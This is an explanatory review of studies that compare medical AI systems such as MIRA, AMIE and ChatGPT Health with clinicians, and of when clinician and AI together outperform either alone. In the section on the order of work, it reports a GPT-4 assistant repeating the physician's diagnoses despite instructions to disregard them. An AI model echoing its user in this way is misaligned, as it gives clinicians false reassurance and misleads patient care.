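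The comparison also depends on whether clinicians can consult references. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports results for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that converses with patients. AMIE answered 58% of difficult medication questions correctly, while primary care physicians answered 48% correctly even with access to references. This is a fairer test than a closed-book exam, because doctors do not have to prescribe from memory.

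A comparison between a physician and a program can favour either one, depending on the information each receives. A physician at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a program that reads the patient's typed messages has only what he thinks to mention. If both get a written summary instead, the physician loses an advantage that she has at work.

Two reasonable measures of performance can rank a system and clinicians differently. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 85 of 100 patients and a group of physicians correctly diagnoses 80. The program is more accurate overall, but it misses three heart attacks while the physicians miss one, so many patients would rather see the physicians.

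### MIRA and the emergency records

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions. Jakob Kather's team in Dresden tested it in a sandbox, an electronic health record system not connected to any working hospital. Another language model played the patient and answered MIRA's questions from the notes of a real emergency case. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), MIRA could choose from more than 85,000 options to order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and arrange admissions. Its average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for six physicians.

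*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI system MIRA on 574 cases with eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Physicians worked through 311 of these cases with the same simulated patient and records. Four of the original six physicians were residents, who were still in specialist training. In reports that Nature published with the team's replies, the reviewers doubted that this group could represent "human physicians" in general. In response, the team recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. MIRA matched this group too, and did better on several measures.

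The medication scores show how much a result can depend on the measure. In the first version of the paper, MIRA scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1% on prescribing the drugs that a patient already took at home. Some physicians had written "continue home meds", as emergency doctors often do, and the scoring counted this as prescribing nothing. A reviewer pointed out that the team had told MIRA to list every drug, so the gap measured obedience to an instruction.

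The team then gave full credit for the phrase. MIRA stayed ahead, but the board-certified physicians now differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions. Even those differences may not be mistakes, because hospitals stock different drugs and several choices can be acceptable. If the record counts as the only right answer, a system gets credit for reproducing the hospital's habits.

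MIRA also ordered more blood tests, requesting 51.1% of those in the records, compared with 34.6% for the first group of physicians. One reviewer objected that an agent which gains accuracy by testing more is "just expensive". The team replied that the extra orders were blood tests, which are cheap and do little harm, rather than scans. This defence is reasonable for one patient, but over thousands of patients, extra blood tests also produce chance abnormalities that somebody has to follow up.

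The result is impressive, especially since the underlying model, GPT-4o, is old by now, but it has considerable limits. The records come from a public dataset that may have been part of GPT-4o's training material, so the model could have seen some of the cases before. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes the tests as retrospective simulations and MIRA as a co-pilot. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that such systems are research developments that hospitals are not yet using.

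### When the physicians are the answer key

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* is a much larger study that used every patient record it could, rather than only those for eight diseases. It covers 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Twenty-five emergency physicians had assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Researchers then had seven language models assign levels from the records, including ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

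The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physician for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa was about 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting is quadratic, so the penalty for a disagreement is the square of its size. If the physician chose level 2, a rating of 3 is off by one and gets a penalty of 1, while a rating of 5 is off by three and gets a penalty of 9.

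The model and the physicians agreed on 61.7% of patients and differed on about 15,000. The study counts each difference as an error by the model because it uses the physicians' decisions as the reference standard. If a physician underestimated the severity of a woman's infection and the model recognised it, the study would still mark the model wrong. This design can show that a model departs from current practice, but not that it is better, since the physicians score 100% by definition. To find out who was right, researchers would need evidence that came from neither the model nor the physicians, such as whether the patient needed intensive care the next day.

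### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE has come closer to real care than MIRA because it has talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment typed their answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses, and the primary care physician received the transcript and a summary. Two patients did not have their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

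Eight weeks after each visit, physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. How good AMIE looks depends on how much of its list we count:

| What counts as correct | Patients out of 98 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The final diagnosis, or something very close, is among AMIE's first seven suggestions | 88 | 90% |
| It is among the first three | 73 | 75% |
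| It is the first suggestion | 55 | 56% |

The 90% figure is the relevant one for a physician who wants to be reminded of possible diagnoses. But a system that acted on its first suggestion would have started from the wrong diagnosis for 43 of the 98 patients.

Evaluators also compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with those of the primary care physicians, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. This doesn't show that the two were equally good on these measures, because a study of 98 patients can miss a modest difference. The physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

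The study had a single arm. Every patient talked to AMIE, so there was no comparison group and the study cannot show whether AMIE improved anybody's care. The physicians could also read AMIE's suggestions before they made their own lists, so the study did not compare AMIE with physicians working without it. Physicians returned 60 surveys about their visits and had read the material in 44 of these cases. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

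Seeing AMIE's list could have made a physician's own list better or worse. If it reminded her of a diagnosis she would have missed, her list improved and AMIE's advantage on that diagnosis disappeared from the comparison. If a wrong suggestion distracted her, her list got worse. AMIE's list may also have influenced the final diagnoses used to judge accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often came from the physician who had received AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with test-confirmed diagnoses, as we would expect if its list had influenced the physician, though unconfirmed cases such as ordinary colds and strains may also be easier to guess. Accuracy remained high in the confirmed group, so this problem does not fully account for the result.

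A physician also watched every conversation live over a video call and could stop it. None had to, but on three occasions a supervisor added or corrected something. In one of these cases, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The clinic's staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The study supports the conclusion that AMIE can take a useful history from patients like these while a doctor watches.

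### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for the general public, so its advice can reach a patient without any clinician in between. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published a test in Nature Medicine. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who plays down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

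- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

It under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies, assigning them too low a level of urgency. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor but none to an emergency department.

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these lowers the overall rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often the product fails real users, because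 that depends on which emergencies they have.

The asthma answers are still worrying. In one, ChatGPT Health identified slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. They did not test clinicians on the same prompts, though, so the study compares the answers with an expert standard and does not show that clinicians would have done better.

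OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was a "misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real situations. Medical Economics reported that the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's instructions were to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

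### How the answer format changes the result

Researchers in Australia tested this objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency vignettes, the models' under-triage rate varied with the format:

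| How the case was put | How the model answered | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | One of the four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| The same patient-style message | One letter only | 21% |

The answers behind the 50% weaken it as confirmation of the original finding. A typical reply told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check his blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the replies into letters, and they often scored replies like this one as C, which counts as a failure. When the models had to give a letter themselves, they chose D every time for this patient.

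So the format can cause acceptable advice to be recorded as an error, or an error as acceptable advice. In an earlier experiment by the same group, removing the forced choice raised GPT-5.2's score on an asthma case from 4 out of 25 to 25 out of 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues at first concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after the second study, in which patient-style messages with free-text answers slightly lowered accuracy across all 60 vignettes, from 81.8% to 78.7%.

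A physician who later reviewed some of the answers disagreed with the original verdict that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler. Three physicians had set the original standard with high agreement, so one reviewer's disagreement does not overturn it. But asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, so the 52% depends heavily on a judgement that clinicians can dispute.

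The reply is persuasive about the headline number but less so about the product. Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings does not depend on how anyone scores a letter. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case. When the message also contained normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of the 16. Normal laboratory results do not protect against suicide, so a safeguard that disappears because of them is unreliable whatever the true triage rate.

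Newer models have also made mistakes on urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 responses to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are far below 52%, but the cases were different, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, also used written cases, 50 in all.

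A system's stated confidence may not help users spot its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, and in 95.6% of all their rated answers, right or wrong.

### Why a score may not carry over to patients

Written cases are easier than real patients in ways the score does not reflect. MIRA's simulated patient drew on notes that doctors wrote after they knew how the case had turned out, and one of Nature's reviewers called it a "perfect historian". A real patient might mention the pain in his calf, the clue to the clot in his lung, only as he is leaving. The team tested the simulation extensively and found it robust, but it still relied on orderly notes. The study also excluded patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous.

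The records may also have contained hints. If MIRA or a physician ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the system returned "N/A", so a result showed that someone at the hospital had thought the test worthwhile. Both MIRA and the physicians could get these hints, but whoever ordered more tests could get more of them.

Results also depend on what the scoring rules reward. A separate simulation compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit cases. Nature Asia reports that AMIE reasoned about treatment as well as the physicians, and that its plans were more precise and followed clinical guidelines more closely. But the researchers had designed the cases around British guidelines, and AMIE could retrieve guidelines as it worked. Under a rubric of this kind, the doctor who withheld a blood thinner from the 82-year-old woman with four falls might lose points,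 unless the designers had thought of patients like her.

A good test can become a poor one in a new setting, even if the program works exactly as before. In the comparison between MIRA and the physicians, 45 of the 311 patients, or about 14%, had a blood clot in the lung. Suppose a program detects 90% of such clots and correctly clears 95% of the patients without one. In this group it would find about 40 of the clots and raise 13 false alarms, so three out of four alarms would be right. In an emergency department where 1% of the patients it examines have a clot, it would find 9 clots among 1,000 patients and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. Hospitals also differ in their equipment, drugs and the way staff write notes, which could lower both the 90% and 95% rates.

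Detecting rare harms takes far larger samples than measuring average accuracy. Nobody had to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. If 3% of conversations truly needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The study makes rates above 3% unlikely but does not rule out lower ones. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44. The researchers would have needed about 3,000 conversations without a stop to make a rate above one in 1,000 equally unlikely.

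Most of these tests also don't follow what happens to the patient afterward. A vignette ends once an answer is chosen. In practice, the man with asthma would use his inhaler again and might or might not report back, and a good clinician plans for both. Brodeur and colleagues checked charts eight weeks later, but only to establish the diagnosis. Neither the patients nor their physicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so nobody knows what would have happened to a patient who followed one.

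AI systems also change faster than studies can evaluate them. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays, and newer models have since replaced both. The published scores may well underestimate what current models can do, but a hospital cannot assume that a newer model makes the same few dangerous mistakes as the old one, or fewer.

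### When a claim of superiority is justified

These problems suggest what to ask of anyone who says that a system is better than clinicians:

- The claim names one task, and the test includes the patients who make it difficult, among them those with unclear diagnoses and those who can go home.
- The clinicians in the comparison do this work regularly and can use the references, colleagues and time that they normally have.
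- Both sides get the information they would have in practice, and neither sees the other's answer first.
- The reference standard does not come from either side. Where experts disagree about the right answer, the scoring accepts more than one.
- The measure counts missed disease, false alarms and unnecessary tests separately, and gives more weight to dangerous errors.
- The sample is large enough to detect the rare harms that would change our minds.
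- Someone has repeated the result at another hospital with the version that patients will actually encounter.
- If the claim is that patients will fare better, a trial has measured how they fared, preferably after assigning them at random.

A claim can be true without meeting every item on the list if it is modest enough. The evidence justifies saying that MIRA diagnosed these eight diseases more accurately than these physicians in a simulation, but not that MIRA is better than emergency physicians.

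Predicting a defined outcome from recorded facts comes closest to meeting the conditions for saying that a system outperforms clinicians. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies covering many kinds of experts. In such studies, the outcome can show whose prediction was right. For example, a patient either returns to hospital within 30 days or does not. Each new formula still needs to be tested in the hospital that intends to use it.

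Recognising one specific pattern in a standard image or tracing is the other good candidate for a task where AI outperforms clinicians. Randomised screening trials have tested this with very large numbers of people, although mostly with radiologists still involved. The ECG program in Busan was better than the physicians at finding heart attacks, but it raised more false alarms, so it was not clearly better overall.

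The broader claims about AI are harder to support. Take the five tasks in which Emanuel and his co-authors say that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians. For none of the five does the evidence here meet all the conditions:

| Task | What the evidence shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | Evaluators rated most of AMIE's conversations with real patients favourably | Physicians taking the same histories, for comparison |
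| Listing possible diagnoses | MIRA was more accurate on eight diseases; AMIE's lists were about as good as those of physicians who could read them | Ambiguous emergencies, and physicians who have not seen the AI's list |
| Specifying tests | MIRA requested more of the recorded blood tests than physicians did | Evidence that the extra tests helped patients |
| Prescribing in line with guidelines | AMIE beat physicians with reference books on difficult medication questions | Real prescriptions and their effects |
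| Managing chronic disease | AMIE matched physicians in simulated cases with several visits | Real patients over months or years |

The claim that AI rivals clinicians is defensible for several of these tasks, at least in simulation. Showing that it outperforms them would require trials in which the AI decides alone for comparable patients, and for most of these tasks such trials would be hard to justify without better safety evidence. The trial of AI advice in Kenyan clinics involved real patients, but it tested clinicians who received the advice, not the AI alone. Researchers can safely test the AI alone on written cases, and a few trials have compared it with physicians working with and without its help.

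## When clinician and AI together do better than either alone

Most tests of AI as an adviser compare how clinicians perform with and without its advice. If they do better with it, that is *augmentation*. *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, is harder to achieve because the clinician with AI must do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

AI advice can improve a physician's performance (augmentation) without making the two together better than either alone (complementarity). For example, if a physician gets 80% of diagnoses right, an AI gets 90%, and the physician with the AI gets 85%, the advice helped the physician, but the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes.

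### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases independently:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 740 |
| Only the AI | 160 |
| Only the clinician | 60 |
| Neither | 40 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI alone gets 900 right and the clinician alone gets 800. The clinician then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. If she keeps every answer they share and never finds the right one when both were wrong, the 740 cases both got right stay right and the 40 both got wrong stay wrong. The number she gets right then depends on how she decides the 220 cases that only one of them got right.

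Let *a* be the share of the 160 in which she adopts the AI's correct answer, and *b* the share of the 60 in which she adopts its wrong one. The pair's score is

740 + 160a + 60(1 − b).

This exceeds 900 only if 60(1 − b) > 160(1 − a). The left side is the number of AI errors she corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers she rejects.

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, she corrects 42 of the AI's errors but rejects 48 of its correct answers, so the pair scores 894, which is 94 more than she would score alone but six fewer than the AI. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, she corrects 30 errors and rejects 16 correct answers, so the pair scores 914. The pair does better in the second case, even though she accepts more of the AI's wrong answers, because the AI is right in most of their disagreements.

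She beats this AI only if she rejects its wrong answers more than about 2.7 times (160/60) as often as its right ones. The ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, in the first example and 5 in the second. If a new version of the AI learned to solve 40 of the 60 cases that only she had solved, she would need a ratio above 8. Augmentation requires much less, since a clinician who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would score 850, compared with 800 on her own, without any insight into when the AI is wrong.

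Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that if the AI is more accurate than the human and the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree, the pair does better than either alone exactly when correct overrides of the AI outnumber wrong ones.

### How often pairs beat their stronger member

The best-known evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human–AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

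Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that human-AI pairs did better on average than the human alone when the human was the stronger member (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). They caution that results varied enormously between experiments and that most of the systems were simple classifiers older than today's language models. The experiments also covered many fields besides medicine, so the averages cannot predict what will happen on a particular ward.

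*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October 2026, found much the same pattern with newer systems. Across 1,955 comparisons, humans performed better with AI assistance than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of these comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than their stronger member (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). The interval includes the earlier estimate of −0.23, so it is unclear whether the shortfall has grown. The remaining comparisons, more than nine in ten, could not have detected complementarity because they did not test the AI alone.

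The clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed fit the pattern. In seven studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the studies, and in all three the clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate.

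In one of those four, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI alone reached 80%. In 440 decisions, they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, which was right 202 times. If they had accepted the AI's answer in those decisions too, they would have gained 238 correct answers and lost 202.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different explanation. In all four unsuccessful studies, the clinicians rejected most of the AI's wrong advice when their first answer had been right, but usually kept their wrong answer when only the AI was right. This under-reliance, the rejection of correct AI advice, did more damage than any reluctance to overrule the AI.

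The largest gain came in a study of only 12 spinal X-rays. Orthopaedists were right 79% of the time alone and 88% with the AI, which was right 78% of the time on its own. Some orthopaedists found the correct answer after both they and the AI had been wrong, a result that the worked example rules out. A second opinion can make a clinician look again even when that opinion is mistaken.

### Overlapping information

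Two assessments are more informative together if each adds information the other lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient and suspects the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both suspect it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%.

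Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease. The physician would flag 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a person she flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, she and the AI would both flag 49 people with the disease but only about ten healthy ones, which raises the chance to 83%. But if the same shadow on an X-ray misleads them both, the AI's agreement adds little. A physician who does not realise this may think the chance is 83% when it is much closer to 6.5%. Economists call this error *correlation neglect*.

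In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's information that the physician already has. For example, if an AI bases its estimate on ten equally informative facts and the physician knows seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. She knows her own accuracy and the AI's, but she combines their estimates as if they shared no facts, so she counts the seven shared facts twice.

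A simple version shows what follows. Suppose background knowledge and the physician's own observations each supply one unit of information, and the AI supplies *s* units. The average squared error is 1/2 for the physician alone and 1/(1 + s) for the AI alone. With an overlap of *o*, the error of the physician with AI is

1/(2 + s) + 2os/(2 + s)².

The second term is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when they share no facts. With an overlap of 0.7, the best arrangement changes as the AI improves (lower error is better):

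| AI's information (s) | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Physician alone |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | Physician with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call the first row *impairment*, because the advice makes the physician worse. The second row is *complementarity*. They call the third *automation*, because the advice still helps the physician but the AI does better alone. If the overlap is below one half, even weak advice helps. Above three quarters, in this example, the best arrangement is always either the physician alone or the AI alone.

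In the model, a physician who perfectly combined the AI's information with her own would never do worse than she would without the advice, or worse than the AI alone. The AI alone therefore outperforms a physician with AI advice only because people combine information badly. Amin and colleagues recommend training people to recognise where their information overlaps with the AI's, and training AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

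They also conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This is too strong even under the model's own assumptions, because an AI can learn only from the information it receives. If much of what matters comes from feeling a patient's abdomen or talking to her husband, the AI may run out of new information before it can outperform a clinician and AI working together.

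The model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure overlap in real medical work. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment with radiologists that partly supports the model. The radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgement, as the model assumes, but they also gave the predictions too little weight, which the model does not assume.

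### Five trials with physicians

Since late 2023, several teams have run randomised trials in which physicians solved written cases with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, now an old model. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

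In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues studied management, meaning choices about treatment and further tests. Ninety-two physicians worked on up to five cases in which new facts emerged step by step.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the university LUMS and his team trained physicians in Pakistan to use language models, then gave half of them GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on the 58 who completed the study.

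In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to work more like a colleague. The model made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and criticised both. Of the 70 physicians who took part, some saw the AI's assessment first, while others gave their own answer before seeing it.

Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, on three rheumatology cases. The trial included 82 physicians, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. It was reported in a preprint, and the results here come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

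| Trial | Physicians | Usual resources | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, trained physicians, GPT-4o | 58 | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above the physicians with AI |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 | 70 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 82 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

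Scores cannot be compared between rows because the tasks and scoring differ. The rheumatology figures show how often the top diagnosis was correct, while the others are points on a grading scheme. Everett and colleagues report 90% for the AI alone in their summary but 87% in their results.

Three of the five trials showed augmentation, and none showed complementarity. In the first trial, GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians without access to it, but giving physicians access raised their scores by only two points. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −4 to 8 points, so the result does not prove that access makes no difference, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The 16-point difference is also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it rests on three runs of GPT-4 on the same few cases.

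In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored nearly as well as GPT-4 alone, but they took about two minutes longer per case than physicians without it. Graders gave points for good answers and deducted none for bad ones, which favours long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the estimated gain fell from 6.5 to 3.7 percentage points. In a separate analysis, the share of answers rated as potentially causing severe harm was no lower with GPT-4 (7.7%) than without it (7.5%). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the information available, the scoring and the interaction with the AI as possible reasons why this trial had better results than the first.

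The rheumatology trial had little room for complementarity or augmentation, because Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than physicians with their usual resources. Physicians who used it were faster, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206. The time saved would be a benefit if accuracy stayed the same, but these physicians rated their confidence at 57% on average and were right only 33% of the time.

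All five trials used written cases. In Amin and colleagues' model, this removes much of the information that only the physician would have, which makes complementarity harder to find. The trials are good evidence that physicians with access to a strong AI do not outperform the AI alone on written cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the same is true on a ward.

### Training and the order of work

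The trial in Pakistan measured the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians, not the effect of training, because Qazi's team trained both groups. The estimated gain from access was 27.5 percentage points, far more than among the untrained physicians in the American trial. Training may explain the larger gain, but the physicians without GPT-4o also scored only 42.6%, compared with 74% in the American trial, which left much more room for improvement. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give everyone the AI and train only half of them.

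Goh and colleagues' data on experience are also inconclusive. Physicians who already used such chatbots more than once a month gained five points, while the others lost half a point, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. Campagner and colleagues suggest showing clinicians examples of the AI's errors and having them practise handling disagreements with it. This kind of training could help in the worked example, because the clinician has to know *when* to override the AI. A course that only taught her to trust it would raise both *a* and *b*.

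Better software may explain part of the difference in results between the first trial and that of Everett and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. GPT-4 alone scored similarly in both trials, yet physicians gained about seven or ten points with the customised version, depending on whether they or the AI went first. The physicians in the later trial were also more used to chatbots, and neither trial randomly assigned physicians to the plain or the customised version. The 75% for usual resources comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's, so those physicians also had a second chance to think. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

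The order of work affected the AI as well as the physicians. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. When an AI repeats a physician's diagnosis, it gives her false reassurance, and she may well count it as a second opinion.

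Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, though the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. The higher score appears to contradict Campagner and colleagues, who recommend that clinicians judge before they see advice, but the worked example shows how both could be right. Seeing a strong AI's answer first may lead a clinician to accept more of its correct answers and more of its wrong ones, and the average can improve as long as wrong ones are rare. If the AI does worse on real patients than on written cases, accepting more of its answers could lower the average. Experiments that plant errors in the advice test this danger directly.

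A hospital could have the physician record her diagnosis while the AI produces its own from the patient's data alone, and then compare the two. This arrangement deserves a trial because neither diagnosis could influence the other before the comparison. Everett and colleagues did not test it, because the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI.

### Is complementarity the right target?

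Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give several reasons why complementarity should not be the only goal. It is relative, so a poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve it by being less bad together than either is alone. It counts only predictive accuracy, so it can hide worse results for one group of patients. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so a physician cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her.

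It also ignores the time and training that a gain requires. In the better version of the worked example, the pair got 914 cases right and the AI alone got 900. If the clinician spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, she works for over 33 hours to gain 14 correct answers, or well over two hours for each. That may be worthwhile for suspected heart attacks but not for mild rashes. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for *efficient* complementarity and to report the time and training involved. A hospital could also ask for both opinions only in cases where a second one is likely to help.

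A clinician and AI together can make more errors than the AI alone and still be safer, if their errors are less serious. In the version where the pair scored 894, the clinician corrected 42 of the AI's errors and introduced 48. If the 42 were missed heart attacks and the 48 were unnecessary blood tests, most patients would prefer the pair, although it failed the test of complementarity. A study should therefore also report which errors the clinician corrected and which she introduced.

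Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless want to keep complementarity and use it for a different purpose. They draw on *reliabilism*, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient usually cannot check a diagnosis, but she can reasonably ask whether this clinician and this AI, working in this way, tend to get such cases right. A record of complementarity is one piece of evidence that the pair does. Other evidence includes whether the results hold up after software updates, whether the test measured the right thing, and whether the people using the system are competent and well supervised.

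The reply succeeds against the objection that complementarity is too narrow, because complementarity no longer has to cover everything that matters. But it also makes the concept less important than its popularity suggests. An AI that gets 900 cases right alone may be a reliable process, and so may a clinician and AI who get 894 right together, even though the pair did worse than the AI alone. Two poor partners can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. A patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis therefore needs to know the pair's error rate more than whether the pair did better than both of its members.

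Complementarity remains the right test of whether keeping the clinician in the decision makes it more accurate than the AI's decision alone. Hospitals may have other reasons to keep her involved, such as noticing that a patient has refused treatment or having someone who can explain the decision to the family. In the version that scored 894, keeping her involved means six more wrong answers per 1,000 cases than using the AI alone, and a hospital that accepts those errors should be able to say what its patients get in return.

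## Accepting and rejecting AI advice

Clinicians can rely on AI advice too much (over-reliance, or automation bias) or too little (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

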